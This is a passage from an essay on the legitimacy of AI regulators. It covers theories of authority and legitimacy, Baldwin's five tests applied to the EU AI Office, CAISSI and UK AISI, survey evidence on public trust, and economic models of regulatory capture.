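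The program may still have a legitimate role. Viehoff considers a government's chief scientist during an epidemic. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit infection, and following the scientist's instructions is the best way to do it, then those instructions may bind them. A legislature could likewise set a limit on a specific risk and make an accurate program's measurements binding. The program's findings would then carry legal and moral weight, which would come from the people who set the limit and can change both the limit and the program.

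### Why capacity is still necessary

A regulator must still be competent. For Raz, it has authority only if people do better by following it, and for Arneson, it has no right to power that it uses badly. Even Estlund, who denies that experts are entitled to rule, requires a procedure that does better than a coin toss. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post, introduces a further argument from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who can say that incompetence takes away the entitlement to power without claiming that knowledge confers it. Brennan uses this to argue that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, which many find repugnant because a vote also marks someone as an equal citizen. An agency has no such status to protect, and if it cannot do its job, it has lost the main reason for holding power over anyone.

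Simmons's emphasis on consent suggests one exception. Two companies that freely and knowingly agree to let an incompetent arbitrator settle their dispute may be bound by the award. AI regulators rarely have such consent from the people they affect, who include users, bystanders and people abroad as well as developers.

The condition is a threshold, so an agency does not have to be the most expert body in its field. If it did, authority would pass to a private laboratory each time the laboratory hired a better team. The public can also want experts in office even though "experts may command" fails. Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that an office with independent authority should go to an expert. He rejects the first, and he thinks the best argument for the second fails with it if the second means that experts have a claim to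 the office. But he leaves voters and institutional designers free to look for expertise when they fill the post.

How much capacity an agency needs depends on the power it claims. An agency that orders a short halt needs sound evidence of one grave danger and a working way to stop the model. An agency that licenses models year after year must also be able to tell dangerous models from merely unfamiliar ones and fit its response to each, which requires access, staff and tests of its own. An agency can therefore have enough capacity to order a halt but far too little to run a licensing system.

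## What makes a regulator legitimate

If competence does not give a regulator the right to regulate, something else must. Political scientists usually look to the votes of the people governed, how officials reach decisions, and the results. They disagree about whether strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another, which matters a good deal for an AI regulator that is expert but answers to almost nobody.

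### Votes, procedures and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about whether the European Union can be democratic, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which citizens take part in politics and their rulers respond to them. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, meaning policies that work and serve the public. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which most people would call procedural legitimacy, and which depends on what happens between the vote and the result. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge it by how accountable policy-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups their work is.

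Scholars often assume that input and output can offset each other. On this view, people may accept an unelected central bank because it keeps inflation low, or accept a costly policy because they voted for it. According to Schmidt and Wood, good procedure cannot make up for bad results or a lack of voter input, but bad procedure can undermine both input and output legitimacy. An agency that held exemplary hearings and then approved dangerous models would get little credit for the hearings. If an agency made good decisions but its officials turned out to have taken bribes, people would stop trusting the decisions too.

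Schmidt and Wood call both votes and results necessary, so the idea that one can offset the other needs a limit. The sensible reading is that a regulator needs a minimum of each and can trade one for the other only above that minimum. Estlund's challenge to the expert supports this reading, because excellent results do not explain why an agency was entitled to pursue them on everybody's behalf.

Results are also a poor way to judge a regulator that exists to prevent rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without regulation, and that a good regulator halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% with no regulator (0.99¹⁰) and about 95% with the good one (0.995¹⁰). Because ten years without a catastrophe are only 1.05 times as likely with the good regulator, the public can learn almost nothing from them about whether the regulator works.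 Officials can point to smaller successes, such as flaws they found before a release, but somebody outside the agency has to be able to check those. Procedure therefore matters more in AI than in, say, food hygiene, where inspectors can count cases of poisoning every month.

The procedural criteria can also conflict with each other. If an agency publishes a list of everyone it consulted, the list may reveal that nearly all of them worked for AI companies. Consulting more people makes this worse if they come from industry too.

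### Five tests for a regulator

Robert Baldwin, Martin Cave and Martin Lodge's textbook *Understanding Regulation* sets out five tests of legitimacy that suit an individual agency better than Scharpf's broad categories do.

1. **Mandate:** has a legislature authorised what the regulator is doing?
2. **Accountability:** does the regulator answer to a suitable body for what it does?
3. **Due process:** are its procedures fair, accessible and open?
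4. **Expertise:** does it know enough to make the judgments it makes?
5. **Efficiency:** does it achieve its aims without excessive cost?

No single test is decisive in their account. Each has known weaknesses, and a regulator's claim to legitimacy depends on how well it does across all five.

A mandate is attractive because elected legislators chose the agency's target, a job that Ashby's theory gives to a separate controller. It also restrains the agency. Shapiro (2019), in *Law, Expertise and Rulemaking Legitimacy*, points out that a legislature's commitment to protect people has limits, and that a company that holds an agency to those limits is upholding the law that gave the agency its power.

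Baldwin (2015), in *Regulatory Excellence and Lucidity*, argues that people could judge a regulator by results alone if its mandate were clear and undisputed. Mandates are usually vague and contested, so the people affected want a fair part in deciding what they mean. His example is Britain's Environment Agency. A 1995 act required an elected minister to issue binding guidance on how the agency should contribute to sustainable development. The guidance that appeared in 2002 referred the agency to the government's objectives in a White Paper, which amounted to a list of ten policies to consider. It left the agency roughly as unsure as before what it had to achieve, and whether the objectives were legal duties or political hopes.

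The EU's AI Act has a similar problem with "systemic risk", which its strictest rules for general-purpose models address. The definition covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a critic could fit almost any bad effect of a popular technology into it. Independent experts narrowed the definition in a code of practice, which they drafted with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Baldwin favours this sort of remedy. In the 1990s Don Cruickshank, who ran the British telecommunications regulator Oftel, began publishing a draft of its annual plan and inviting companies and consumers to comment, partly at a public meeting. Consultation lets people outside the agency see and dispute its choices, though it cannot make a vague law precise.

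Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition of accountability in 2007. An actor has to explain its conduct to a forum (information), the forum can question the actor (debate) and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Kessler's appearance before the House committee in July 2026 involved more debate than information or judgment. The members asked pointed questions but had little information because he brought no technical evaluation for them to examine. The hearing itself produced no judgment, although Congress could still impose a consequence because it decides the bureau's budget.

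Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses Bovens's steps to rate existing arrangements for overseeing AI. He rates accountability as "strained" for COMPAS, a program that helps American courts estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, because the developer's secrecy about its method hampers the first step. He rates it "strong" for AI medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions and reports of harm, questions manufacturers before advisory committees, and can order recalls. Rost stresses that these ratings are his own. They also mostly concern how well the makers of AI systems answer to others, so a strong rating does not mean that anyone holds the agency itself to account.

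Due process and efficiency often conflict. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, say that a legitimate agency must at a minimum be open about its operations, treat everybody fairly, keep to its mandate and get results. They think American agencies lose legitimacy when they ignore obvious harms, and also when they add so many procedural stages that a decision takes years. Extra stages tend to help whoever can pay lawyers to attend them all. They propose two new oversight offices but say they are less concerned for now with the effect on operating costs, so it remains unclear whether their own plan would be efficient.

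### A standard for international bodies

Elections are little help in judging an international body, because there is no world electorate. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a different standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). It requires more than usefulness to the institution's members but less than full justice, which no existing institution would meet.

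Buchanan and Keohane's standard begins with the continuing consent of democratic states, since a dictator's consent is little evidence of what his subjects accept. The institution must also not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and must have integrity, meaning that its behaviour roughly matches its own declared procedures and goals. They treat these as matters of degree, so an institution that meets more of them, and meets them more fully, has a stronger claim to legitimacy. Finally, outsiders need enough reliable information to check all this, and the institution must be willing to revise its goals when their criticism is sound.

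Buchanan and Keohane still count results, but compare them with what another institution could realistically achieve. This is stricter than asking whether an institution is better than nothing, without requiring it to be perfect. Their account is weakest on consent, because a treaty that a parliament ratified decades ago falls far short of the agreement of living citizens, and ratification gives people in non-democratic states no say. Buchanan and Keohane rely on outside criticism to make up for this, which helps people who are free to criticise more than those who are not.

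No worldwide body can yet order a developer to withdraw a model, so for AI the standard is mainly useful to anyone designing such a body. It is also relevant to national decisions with foreign effects. If legitimacy came only from votes, the US government could have offered nothing to the foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Under Buchanan and Keohane's requirements, those customers would at least receive evidence they could check and an argument they could answer.

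### When effectiveness makes a regulator less legitimate

Governments usually want a digital regulator to be expert, quick, adaptable and on good terms with industry. Moss argues in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy* (2025) that each of these qualities can make a regulator both more effective and less legitimate.

Expertise makes decisions harder for the public to follow. A regulator that moves quickly has to act before the evidence is in, which undermines its usual defence that it only follows the evidence. An adaptable regulator keeps adjusting its rules, and each adjustment takes them further from what elected politicians approved. Moss cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which accepts that flexible rules may give officials more discretion and lead to case-by-case trade-offs. Cooperating with companies lets a regulator learn things it could not find out alone,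 but it also lets those companies help shape the rules meant to restrain them.

The American events of June 2026 illustrate this. Lutnick's directive was effective because it was fast, but that speed left no time to publish evidence or hear objections. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was also quick and avoided a fight, but because it followed a private request, there was no rule for the public to read and no order for excluded customers to contest.

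Moss makes a theoretical argument and does not measure how often the conflict occurs. The conflict is probably less severe than he suggests, because a regulator can design its procedures to reduce it, for instance by revising its technical rules on a known date each year after inviting comments. Slowness also has drawbacks because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, people lose respect for an agency that watches harm continue.

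Moss would keep regulators independent but make them explain their choices in terms ordinary people can follow, and let the public question those reasons and help to shape them. He does not think leaving everything to experts would solve the problem, because many decisions involve a conflict of values, such as free speech against protection from harm. He also opposes handing decisions back to politicians, who usually know less about the technology and may want to control what people can say online. One way to involve the public is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and deliberate. Moss reports a sensible worry that if an assembly made the final decision, its members would not be accountable to the people who were not there. An AI regulator would also have to keep some test results from an assembly because those results could help attackers, but it could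 still ask the assembly how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful model.

### What people believe about regulators

The discussion so far concerns whether a regulator's claim to rule is justified. Sociologists usually study perceived legitimacy, which is whether people believe that claim. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in this second sense and applies it to more than regulators. It covers the power that search engines, social media platforms and AI models have over what people see and what they can get, as well as public agencies that automate their decisions. It offers three principles for making people more likely to accept such power.

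Integration means the important rules for AI should be made by institutions the public already recognises as authoritative, such as legislatures, agencies or professional bodies with public duties. Familiarity means people should be able to find the rules and foresee how they will apply. Abiri suggests plain-language rulebooks, a public log of changes and short statements of reasons. Contestation means people should be able to have a decision reviewed by someone impartial who can see the full record and change the outcome.

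Abiri illustrates the need for integration using the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks such a panel can make individual decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Similarly, if no legislature had authorised a regulator, a generous appeals process would make its decisions fairer but would not resolve doubts about its right to make them.

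Abiri relies heavily on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who has spent decades studying why people obey authorities. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, how fair they thought the procedure was affected their view of the authorities more than whether they got what they wanted. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law. In Abiri's summary of this research, the things that matter most are having a say, dealing with neutral officials, being treated with respect and getting an explanation one can understand.

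It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI regulation. Tyler's respondents had met a police officer or a judge, and Cohen and colleagues note that some of the leading work in the field focuses on criminal justice and family law. Very few chatbot users will ever meet an AI regulator. Developers will, but a company with shareholders and a legal department may not respond to courtesy the way a driver does at a traffic stop.

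Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues challenged the main finding in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They ran many experiments, some with invented scenarios and some in real settings, that separated how a decision was made from whether participants liked it. Getting the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision, though procedure also made some difference.

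The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Tyler asked people how fair a procedure had *seemed*, and someone who has just lost a case is more likely to think that the judge was biased. An agency can change its procedures but has much less control over how fair they seem to the losing side. Accepting one decision is also different from thinking that an institution is entitled to decide. A careful hearing by an AI regulator is unlikely to make a developer accept losing a product launch, so the case for holding one should depend on whether the developer is owed a hearing and might be right.

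Surveys about AI regulators mostly measure whether people trust governments to regulate effectively, which is different from whether they consider the regulators legitimate. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 countries, along with a separate American sample, and asked how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not. In an earlier Pew survey of 5,410 American adults, from August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, as did 53% of the 1,013 AI experts Pew surveyed separately.

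The gap between the two American figures may be partly due to wording, since one question was about the country and the other about its government. More importantly, both questions were about regulating AI *effectively*. Someone who thinks the US government has every right to control AI but will do it badly should answer "no confidence", and someone who thinks the EU is competent but has no business interfering should answer "trust". The surveys therefore mainly measure perceived capacity. Measuring perceived legitimacy would require asking whether a named body is entitled to decide, and whether a developer ought to obey it even when the developer thinks it is wrong. The Pew surveys also came before the June 2026 directive, which was the first time many people saw a government restrict a model they used.

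Even a perfect survey of public belief could not settle whether a regulator is legitimate. Abiri reports an experiment in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see government policies as more legitimate, even the censorship of online speech. Fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form. If belief were all that mattered, the Chinese government could have made censorship more legitimate just by giving it a legal form. Moss adds that people may accept an arrangement simply because they cannot imagine another one.

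Someone who thinks an agency has the right to regulate normally has a reason, such as that a parliament voted to give it that right. If the parliament never did, the belief is mistaken, however many people share it. Conversely, an agency that withdraws a dangerous but popular model may be acting within its rights even if most of the public is furious.

Perceived legitimacy is still worth having, because an agency with few inspectors depends on companies obeying without being forced to. Public acceptance is also some evidence that an agency is legitimate, provided that people know what it does and can criticise it freely.

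### The EU AI Office, CAISSI and UK AISI

The table applies Baldwin, Cave and Lodge's five tests to one body that can forbid a model and two that cannot. The verdicts are rough, and a reasonable critic could move several up or down a step.

| Test | EU AI Office | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Strong: the AI Act defines its powers, though "systemic risk" is broad | Weak: a department created it and can redirect it | Weak: ministers created it and can redirect it |
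| Accountability | Fairly strong on paper: the Commission answers to the European Parliament and EU courts | Weak: it answers upwards and has stopped publishing research | Moderate: a minister answers to Parliament for it |
| Due process | Good on paper, with little practice so far | Weak: private agreements with developers | Weak to moderate: private agreements, but many published methods |
| Expertise | Uncertain: a small staff for a very wide job | Hard to judge from outside | Strong: well funded, with a public research record |
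| Efficiency | Too early to tell | Cheap, with few visible results | Promising but hard to measure |

The EU AI Office and UK AISI have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states gave the AI Office its powers by law. But its staff is small for a job that includes much besides testing advanced models, and it may struggle to tell a good safety case from a merely plausible one. A scientific panel of independent experts can help, but advisers cannot replace staff who work with the models every day. UK AISI lacks a law of its own, but it has the money and the people, and researchers elsewhere can use its testing software and read its papers.

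That absence allowed British ministers to change the institute's focus without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Commerce Department has likewise renamed its testing centre twice since the middle of 2025. A government that wanted to redirect the AI Office in the same way would have to amend the AI Act, although the Commission has a good deal of room to choose its priorities.

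CAISSI does worst. Its mandate is as weak as UK AISI's, and it has far less money. Its staff may be very able, but outsiders have no good way to tell because it has not published research. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about international bodies, but their comparison with feasible alternatives is useful here, because UK AISI shows that a government can run a better-funded and more open testing body without giving it any power to compel. CAISSI also gets little credit for efficiency despite its low budget, since even cheap reports are a waste if nobody can check them.

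The AI Office's main weakness is its limited expertise in evaluating models, which more money and better recruitment could fix within a few years. A short act of Parliament could fix UK AISI's main weakness, which is that ministers are free to change its purpose. Neither remedy would work for the other body, because doubling UK AISI's budget would not restrict ministers, and a second AI Act would not give the AI Office more expertise.

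### Does a body that only tests need less legitimacy?

One could object that UK AISI's weak mandate is not a defect, because the institute tests models only by agreement. Anyone may examine a product with the owner's permission and say what they think of it, as university laboratories do without an act of Parliament. If authority is the power to impose duties, as Viehoff defines it, a body that imposes none does not need a right to rule.

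Advice can have the force of a rule when somebody else acts on it. Credit rating agencies officially publish opinions about whether borrowers will repay. From the 1970s, American regulators wrote those opinions into the rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, so a downgrade could oblige a firm to raise money or sell assets. The agencies gained a good deal of public power, although nobody had elected or appointed them to use it.

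CAISSI is in a similar position because, on Kessler's account, it assesses the risks of a model that his bureau can then restrict. A company that declines a voluntary CAISSI test therefore takes a risk that it would not take by declining a university's test. In Britain, no neighbouring office has used UK AISI's findings to shut down a model. CAISSI therefore needs more legitimacy than UK AISI, although it currently has less.

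A testing body also makes value judgments even when nobody acts on its findings immediately. It decides whether to spend its time on biological weapons, cyberattacks or the effects of chatbots on children, and developers tend to prepare for the tests they expect. If it wrongly reports that a model is safe, the people who relied on the report bear the harm.

A body that only tests AI models can have a weaker mandate than one that can ban them, and developers have less need of a formal way to challenge it. But it needs just as much expertise, and arguably more openness, because its findings are all it offers. These lower requirements apply only while its findings are advisory. If Parliament required models to pass UK AISI's tests before being sold in Britain, the institute's staff would be deciding which models people could buy, and whoever set the pass mark would need Parliament's authority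 to do so.

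## Regulatory capture: what it is, how it works and how it is shown

If Parliament made UK AISI's tests a condition of sale, a pass would be very valuable to developers, and they would care where the institute set the pass mark. Even an agency with a sound mandate and plenty of capacity can come to serve the companies it oversees. This is called regulatory capture, and critics allege it far more often than they prove it.

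### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say that an industry has captured regulation when it has deliberately directed the law or its application, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own interests. They mostly discuss companies, but they accept that a trade union or a campaign group could also capture regulation.

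Suppose an AI agency drops a plan to require developers to test for some danger before release, and the developers are delighted. The agency could have dropped it for several reasons.

| Explanation | What happened inside | Is it capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | Developers argued against the test, and officials weighed their case against others | No, unless the pressure moved policy away from the public interest |
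| Honest agreement | Officials concluded for themselves that the test did not work | No |
| Incompetence | Officials did not understand the danger | No: the developers were lucky |
| Political interference | A minister ordered the change for reasons of his own | No, unless the developers got him to do it |
| Capture | Developers set out to kill a test that the public needed, and succeeded, as they had before | Yes |

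All five look the same from outside. The table also shows that capture can happen without anyone breaking the law. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers statutes as well as officials' decisions, so an industry that works through a minister or a legislature can capture regulation without approaching the agency.

Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. Suppose a set of rules would do the public 60 units of net good if nobody interfered. If an industry's influence cuts this to 20, the rules are worse than they should be but the public is still better off with them. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the figure falls to −10, the public would do better with no rules or with a new agency, and the capture is strong. They expect weak capture to be fairly common and think earlier writers were too quick to assume the strong kind.

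Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies are likely to shape any rules meant to restrain them. This is one of his reasons for relying on general law, such as liability for harm, instead of new statutes for AI. The prediction may well be right, but it supports his conclusion only if the capture would be strong, or if general law would protect the public better than weakly captured rules. He would have to show one of these for the particular rules in question.

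### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

1. a statement of the public interest that an opponent could dispute and show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Some people define the public interest as what voters and their representatives choose repeatedly over time, and others want economists to add up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these definitions. In an essay for ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter later suggested defining the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. This is practical where a clear statute exists. The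 US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no statute of its own, so a critic who thinks that developers have captured it must first say what the centre was supposed to do. The suggestion also fails when an industry has captured the legislature, because the statute then reflects what the industry wanted.

Most accusations of capture fail because they lack evidence about what the industry did. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised the railway president Charles Perkins not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, although generations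 of scholars have quoted it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

Economists have often inferred capture simply from who gained from a regulation. In 1992 Kip Viscusi noted that large American textile companies, having paid to comply with limits on cotton dust, no longer asked for changes to them. He presumed that the companies liked the cost the limits imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because the public supports them or because changing anything in Washington is hard. They quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is nearly certain to find some.

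The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes until Congress abolished it. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that such agencies generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Carpenter and Moss think this American case comes closest to full proof of capture, but it falls short of their standard because they find the evidence that airlines *caused* the board's policies elusive.

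They admit that such a high standard of proof will miss some real capture. That is acceptable when a scholar is accusing named officials of serving an industry, but the standard is too strict for designing a new agency, because a legislature can reasonably take precautions against capture before anyone has proved it.

### Barriers to entry and weakened rules

An industry can want more regulation or less. Established companies may welcome rules that keep newcomers out, because they can then charge more. Carpenter and Moss call the resulting problem entry-barrier capture, and it was the main worry of the scholars who developed capture theory in the mid-twentieth century. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies save on compliance costs by getting officials to weaken a rule, enforce it loosely or not write it at all.

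Warnings about capture in recent decades have mostly concerned corrosion. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised, which removed those limits without replacing them. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of deregulation by shifting a jurisdictional boundary. They also think corrosion is easier for an industry to organise, because every company gains from lower costs, while an entry barrier helps some companies and hurts others. The AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided rules.

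A barrier to entry is not by itself evidence of capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can make people safer and still favour big companies. American drug makers have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can afford the trials far more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs drove many small banks out. An expensive safety test for AI models would have the same side effect. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the big developers obtained a costlier test than safety required, which is much harder than showing that they can afford it.

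The two kinds of capture also call for different remedies. If established companies have obtained a licence requirement that only excludes rivals, a government can repeal it. If they have instead spent years weakening a useful rule, repeal would complete the damage, and it is better to replace the rule or the agency.

### Rules in exchange for political support

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known statement in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treated regulation as something with a demand and a supply. In his account, companies demand it because a government can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, and politicians supply it because they need support to stay in office. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

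The exchange depends on how many people share the gains and losses. Imagine a rule that raises prices by $5 a year for each of ten million customers and brings five companies $8 million each. The customers lose $50 million and the companies gain $40 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But no customer will spend more than $5 to fight it, and most will never hear of it. Each company can spend $1 million supporting the rule and still gain $7 million, and five companies can easily agree on a plan. The companies then give politicians lobbying help, campaign money and jobs after they leave office, and the politicians vote for the rule. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took the reasoning about small and large groups from the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler's main examples were state laws that limited the weight of lorries, which competed with the railways, and laws that required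 a licence to practise an occupation.

Stigler thought that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A later retrospective in ProMarket lists this claim first among the weaknesses of his article, because it is overstated. Customers do sometimes organise, and by 1976 Peltzman had revised the theory so that politicians balance several groups and do not always favour business. Congress also abolished the protection that airlines had enjoyed for decades, which is hard to reconcile with Stigler's claim. The theory still predicts a risk of capture where a few companies have a great deal to gain and each member of a large public has little to lose. Advanced AI fits the first condition well because it has very few leading developers. It fits the second less well if people believe that they could lose their jobs or their lives through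 a failure of regulation.

### A legislature, an agency and a firm

Stigler says little about how an agency could serve an industry while a legislature is watching. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) answer that the agency can withhold information that the legislature doesn't have.

Their model has three players: Congress, an agency and a firm whose product Congress needs. The firm may be naturally cheap or expensive to run, and it knows which, but Congress does not. Congress pays the firm's costs plus a fee for its managers' effort to reduce them, and sends the agency to investigate. The agency either finds proof of the firm's type or finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it, so it can lie only by reporting that it found nothing.

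Some illustrative numbers show what the firm gains from that lie. Suppose that effort costs the managers half its square, so an effort of 15 costs them 112.5. Congress must then pay an expensive firm a fee of 112.5 to make that effort. A cheap firm starts with costs 10 units lower, so it reaches the same result with an effort of 5, which costs only 12.5. If it passes itself off as expensive, it can collect 112.5 and keep 100. Congress can stop the pretence only by openly letting the firm keep the same 100. But if the agency reports proof that the firm is cheap, Congress pays only for the effort the firm makes and the firm loses the 100, so hiding the finding is worth 100 to the firm.

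The firm would like to share some of this with the agency, but doing so is wasteful. A cash bribe risks prosecution, and a lavish dinner or a promised job is worth less to the official than it costs the company. Suppose each unit of benefit that the agency receives costs the firm 1.25. The most the firm can usefully deliver is then 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80. If the agency gains at least 80 more from reporting the finding than from hiding it, the firm cannot outbid the truth:

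1.25 × (agency's income if it reports − its income if it stays silent) ≥ 100

In Laffont and Tirole's notation, the condition is (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ, where λ is the waste in each transfer, s₁ and s₀ are the agency's two incomes, and Φ is the firm's stake. Congress can help meet this condition by increasing the left side or by reducing the firm's stake.

Congress can make the left side larger by raising the reward for reporting to 80. It pays the reward only when the agency proves that a firm has low costs. If half of all firms have low costs and the agency finds proof half the time, Congress pays in a quarter of cases, and the average payment is 20. Raising this money through taxes distorts the economy. Laffont and Tirole put the cost of that distortion at around 30 cents per dollar in the United States, so the average loss to society is about 6.

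Congress can also make the right side smaller. If it asks an expensive firm for an effort of only 10, the fee falls to 50. A cheap firm can match that result with no effort, but now it keeps only 50, so a reward of 50 ÷ 1.25 = 40 is enough to make the agency honest. The drawback is that a firm that really is expensive cuts its costs less than it could. Laffont and Tirole show that Congress does best by both rewarding the agency and giving the firm weaker incentives than it would if nobody could influence the agency. Their general lesson, kept in the abstract of the 1991 published version, is to counter capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake.

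A government could also make influence more expensive. If each unit that reached the agency cost the firm 2 instead of 1.25, a reward of 50 would protect a stake of 100. Gift bans and waiting periods before officials join a company work this way.

The same reasoning applies to an agency that tests AI models. Its staff might find that a model gives dangerous help to attackers, and the developer might have a great deal to lose if they report it. The first remedy would be to reward testers with funding and promotion when they report problems that are later confirmed. The second would be to make an early finding less damaging to the developer, for instance by requiring a repair and a new test instead of a ban. The developer would then spend less on keeping the finding quiet, but it would also have less reason to make the model safe in the first place. Congress makes the same sacrifice when it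 lets a high-cost firm work less hard.

Laffont and Tirole found that other pressure groups can add to the industry's influence instead of cancelling it out. Suppose the firm's factory pollutes, and Congress orders less output when it is poorly informed about costs. Local environmentalists then want Congress to stay uninformed because they get less pollution, and the firm wants the same because it keeps its 100. Congress has to pay the agency to resist both. In this version of the model, better-organised environmentalists increase the firm's profit. The result changes if Congress can manage without an expensive firm's product. It can then offer terms that only a cheap firm would accept, so a cheap firm gains nothing by pretending to be expensive. A credible willingness to shut a firm down therefore protects against capture as well as against the danger itself.

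The model's central assumption, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledge, is a generous one that Congress wants what is best for society. In Stigler's account, by contrast, politicians sell the rules. If companies also influence the legislature, nobody in the model has a reason to pay the agency for honesty.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, when Congress sets the rewards correctly, no firm pays a bribe because a bribe would not work. But fear of bribery has still changed the rules and made them less efficient. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg. An investigator who finds no payments has therefore learned little about how much the industry's potential influence has shaped policy.

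### Information, outlook and threats

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency learns the truth and decides whether to report it. Many real agencies never learn the truth, because the companies hold the data and employ most of the people who understand it. Officials who rely on a company's own account are like Ashby's regulator that cannot tell one disturbance from another.

A company can also hide things by supplying too much information. Law professor Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how this happens in the United States. Agencies there generally have to consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, with no limit on length. Courts may later overturn the rule because officials overlooked a point, so a company's lawyers have good reason to raise every possible point. Officials spend their time answering thousands of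 pages of technical comment. Public-interest groups with two or three staff cannot keep up and drop out. The officials then hear mainly from the industry, even though nobody has lied or bribed anyone.

An agency's dependence on companies for information becomes capture when the companies deliberately use their advantage, by withholding results or overwhelming officials with documents, and move the rules away from the public interest as a result. A developer that answers an agency's questions fully and honestly is doing what the public would want, so dependence alone is not capture. An agency that runs its own tests has some defence because it can check a company's claims against its own findings.

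James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied bank regulators before the financial crisis of 2008, adds a form of influence that works through regulators' beliefs, which he calls cultural capture in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Officials tend to favour the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. A young bank examiner who admires financiers, went to university with several and meets them every week may come to share their view that markets regulate themselves. He would sincerely deny that the industry had influenced him.

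This is plausible, and it may matter more than money in a field like AI, where officials and company researchers often trained in the same laboratories. It is also very hard to prove, because a regulator who thinks like the industry may have been persuaded by good arguments. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual standard, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and companies deliberately set out to produce it. This keeps "capture" from becoming an insult for anyone who agrees with a company. But it also excludes much of what Kwak describes, since friendship and admiration can bias an official without anyone planning it. The public needs protection from that bias even if it does not count as capture.

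Companies can also use threats. A regulator who wants to serve the public may hold back because an industry can attack the agency in court or in Congress. Laffont and Tirole mention a milder form, in which companies do not publicly criticise an agency's management and officials, who want to avoid trouble, favour them in return.

### Banks with two regulators

Testing for capture is difficult because companies often choose their regulator. Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, switched to a different federal regulator in 2007 as its existing regulators grew more worried about its business. If companies that switch later fail, a researcher cannot tell whether the new regulator was lax or risky companies sought it out.

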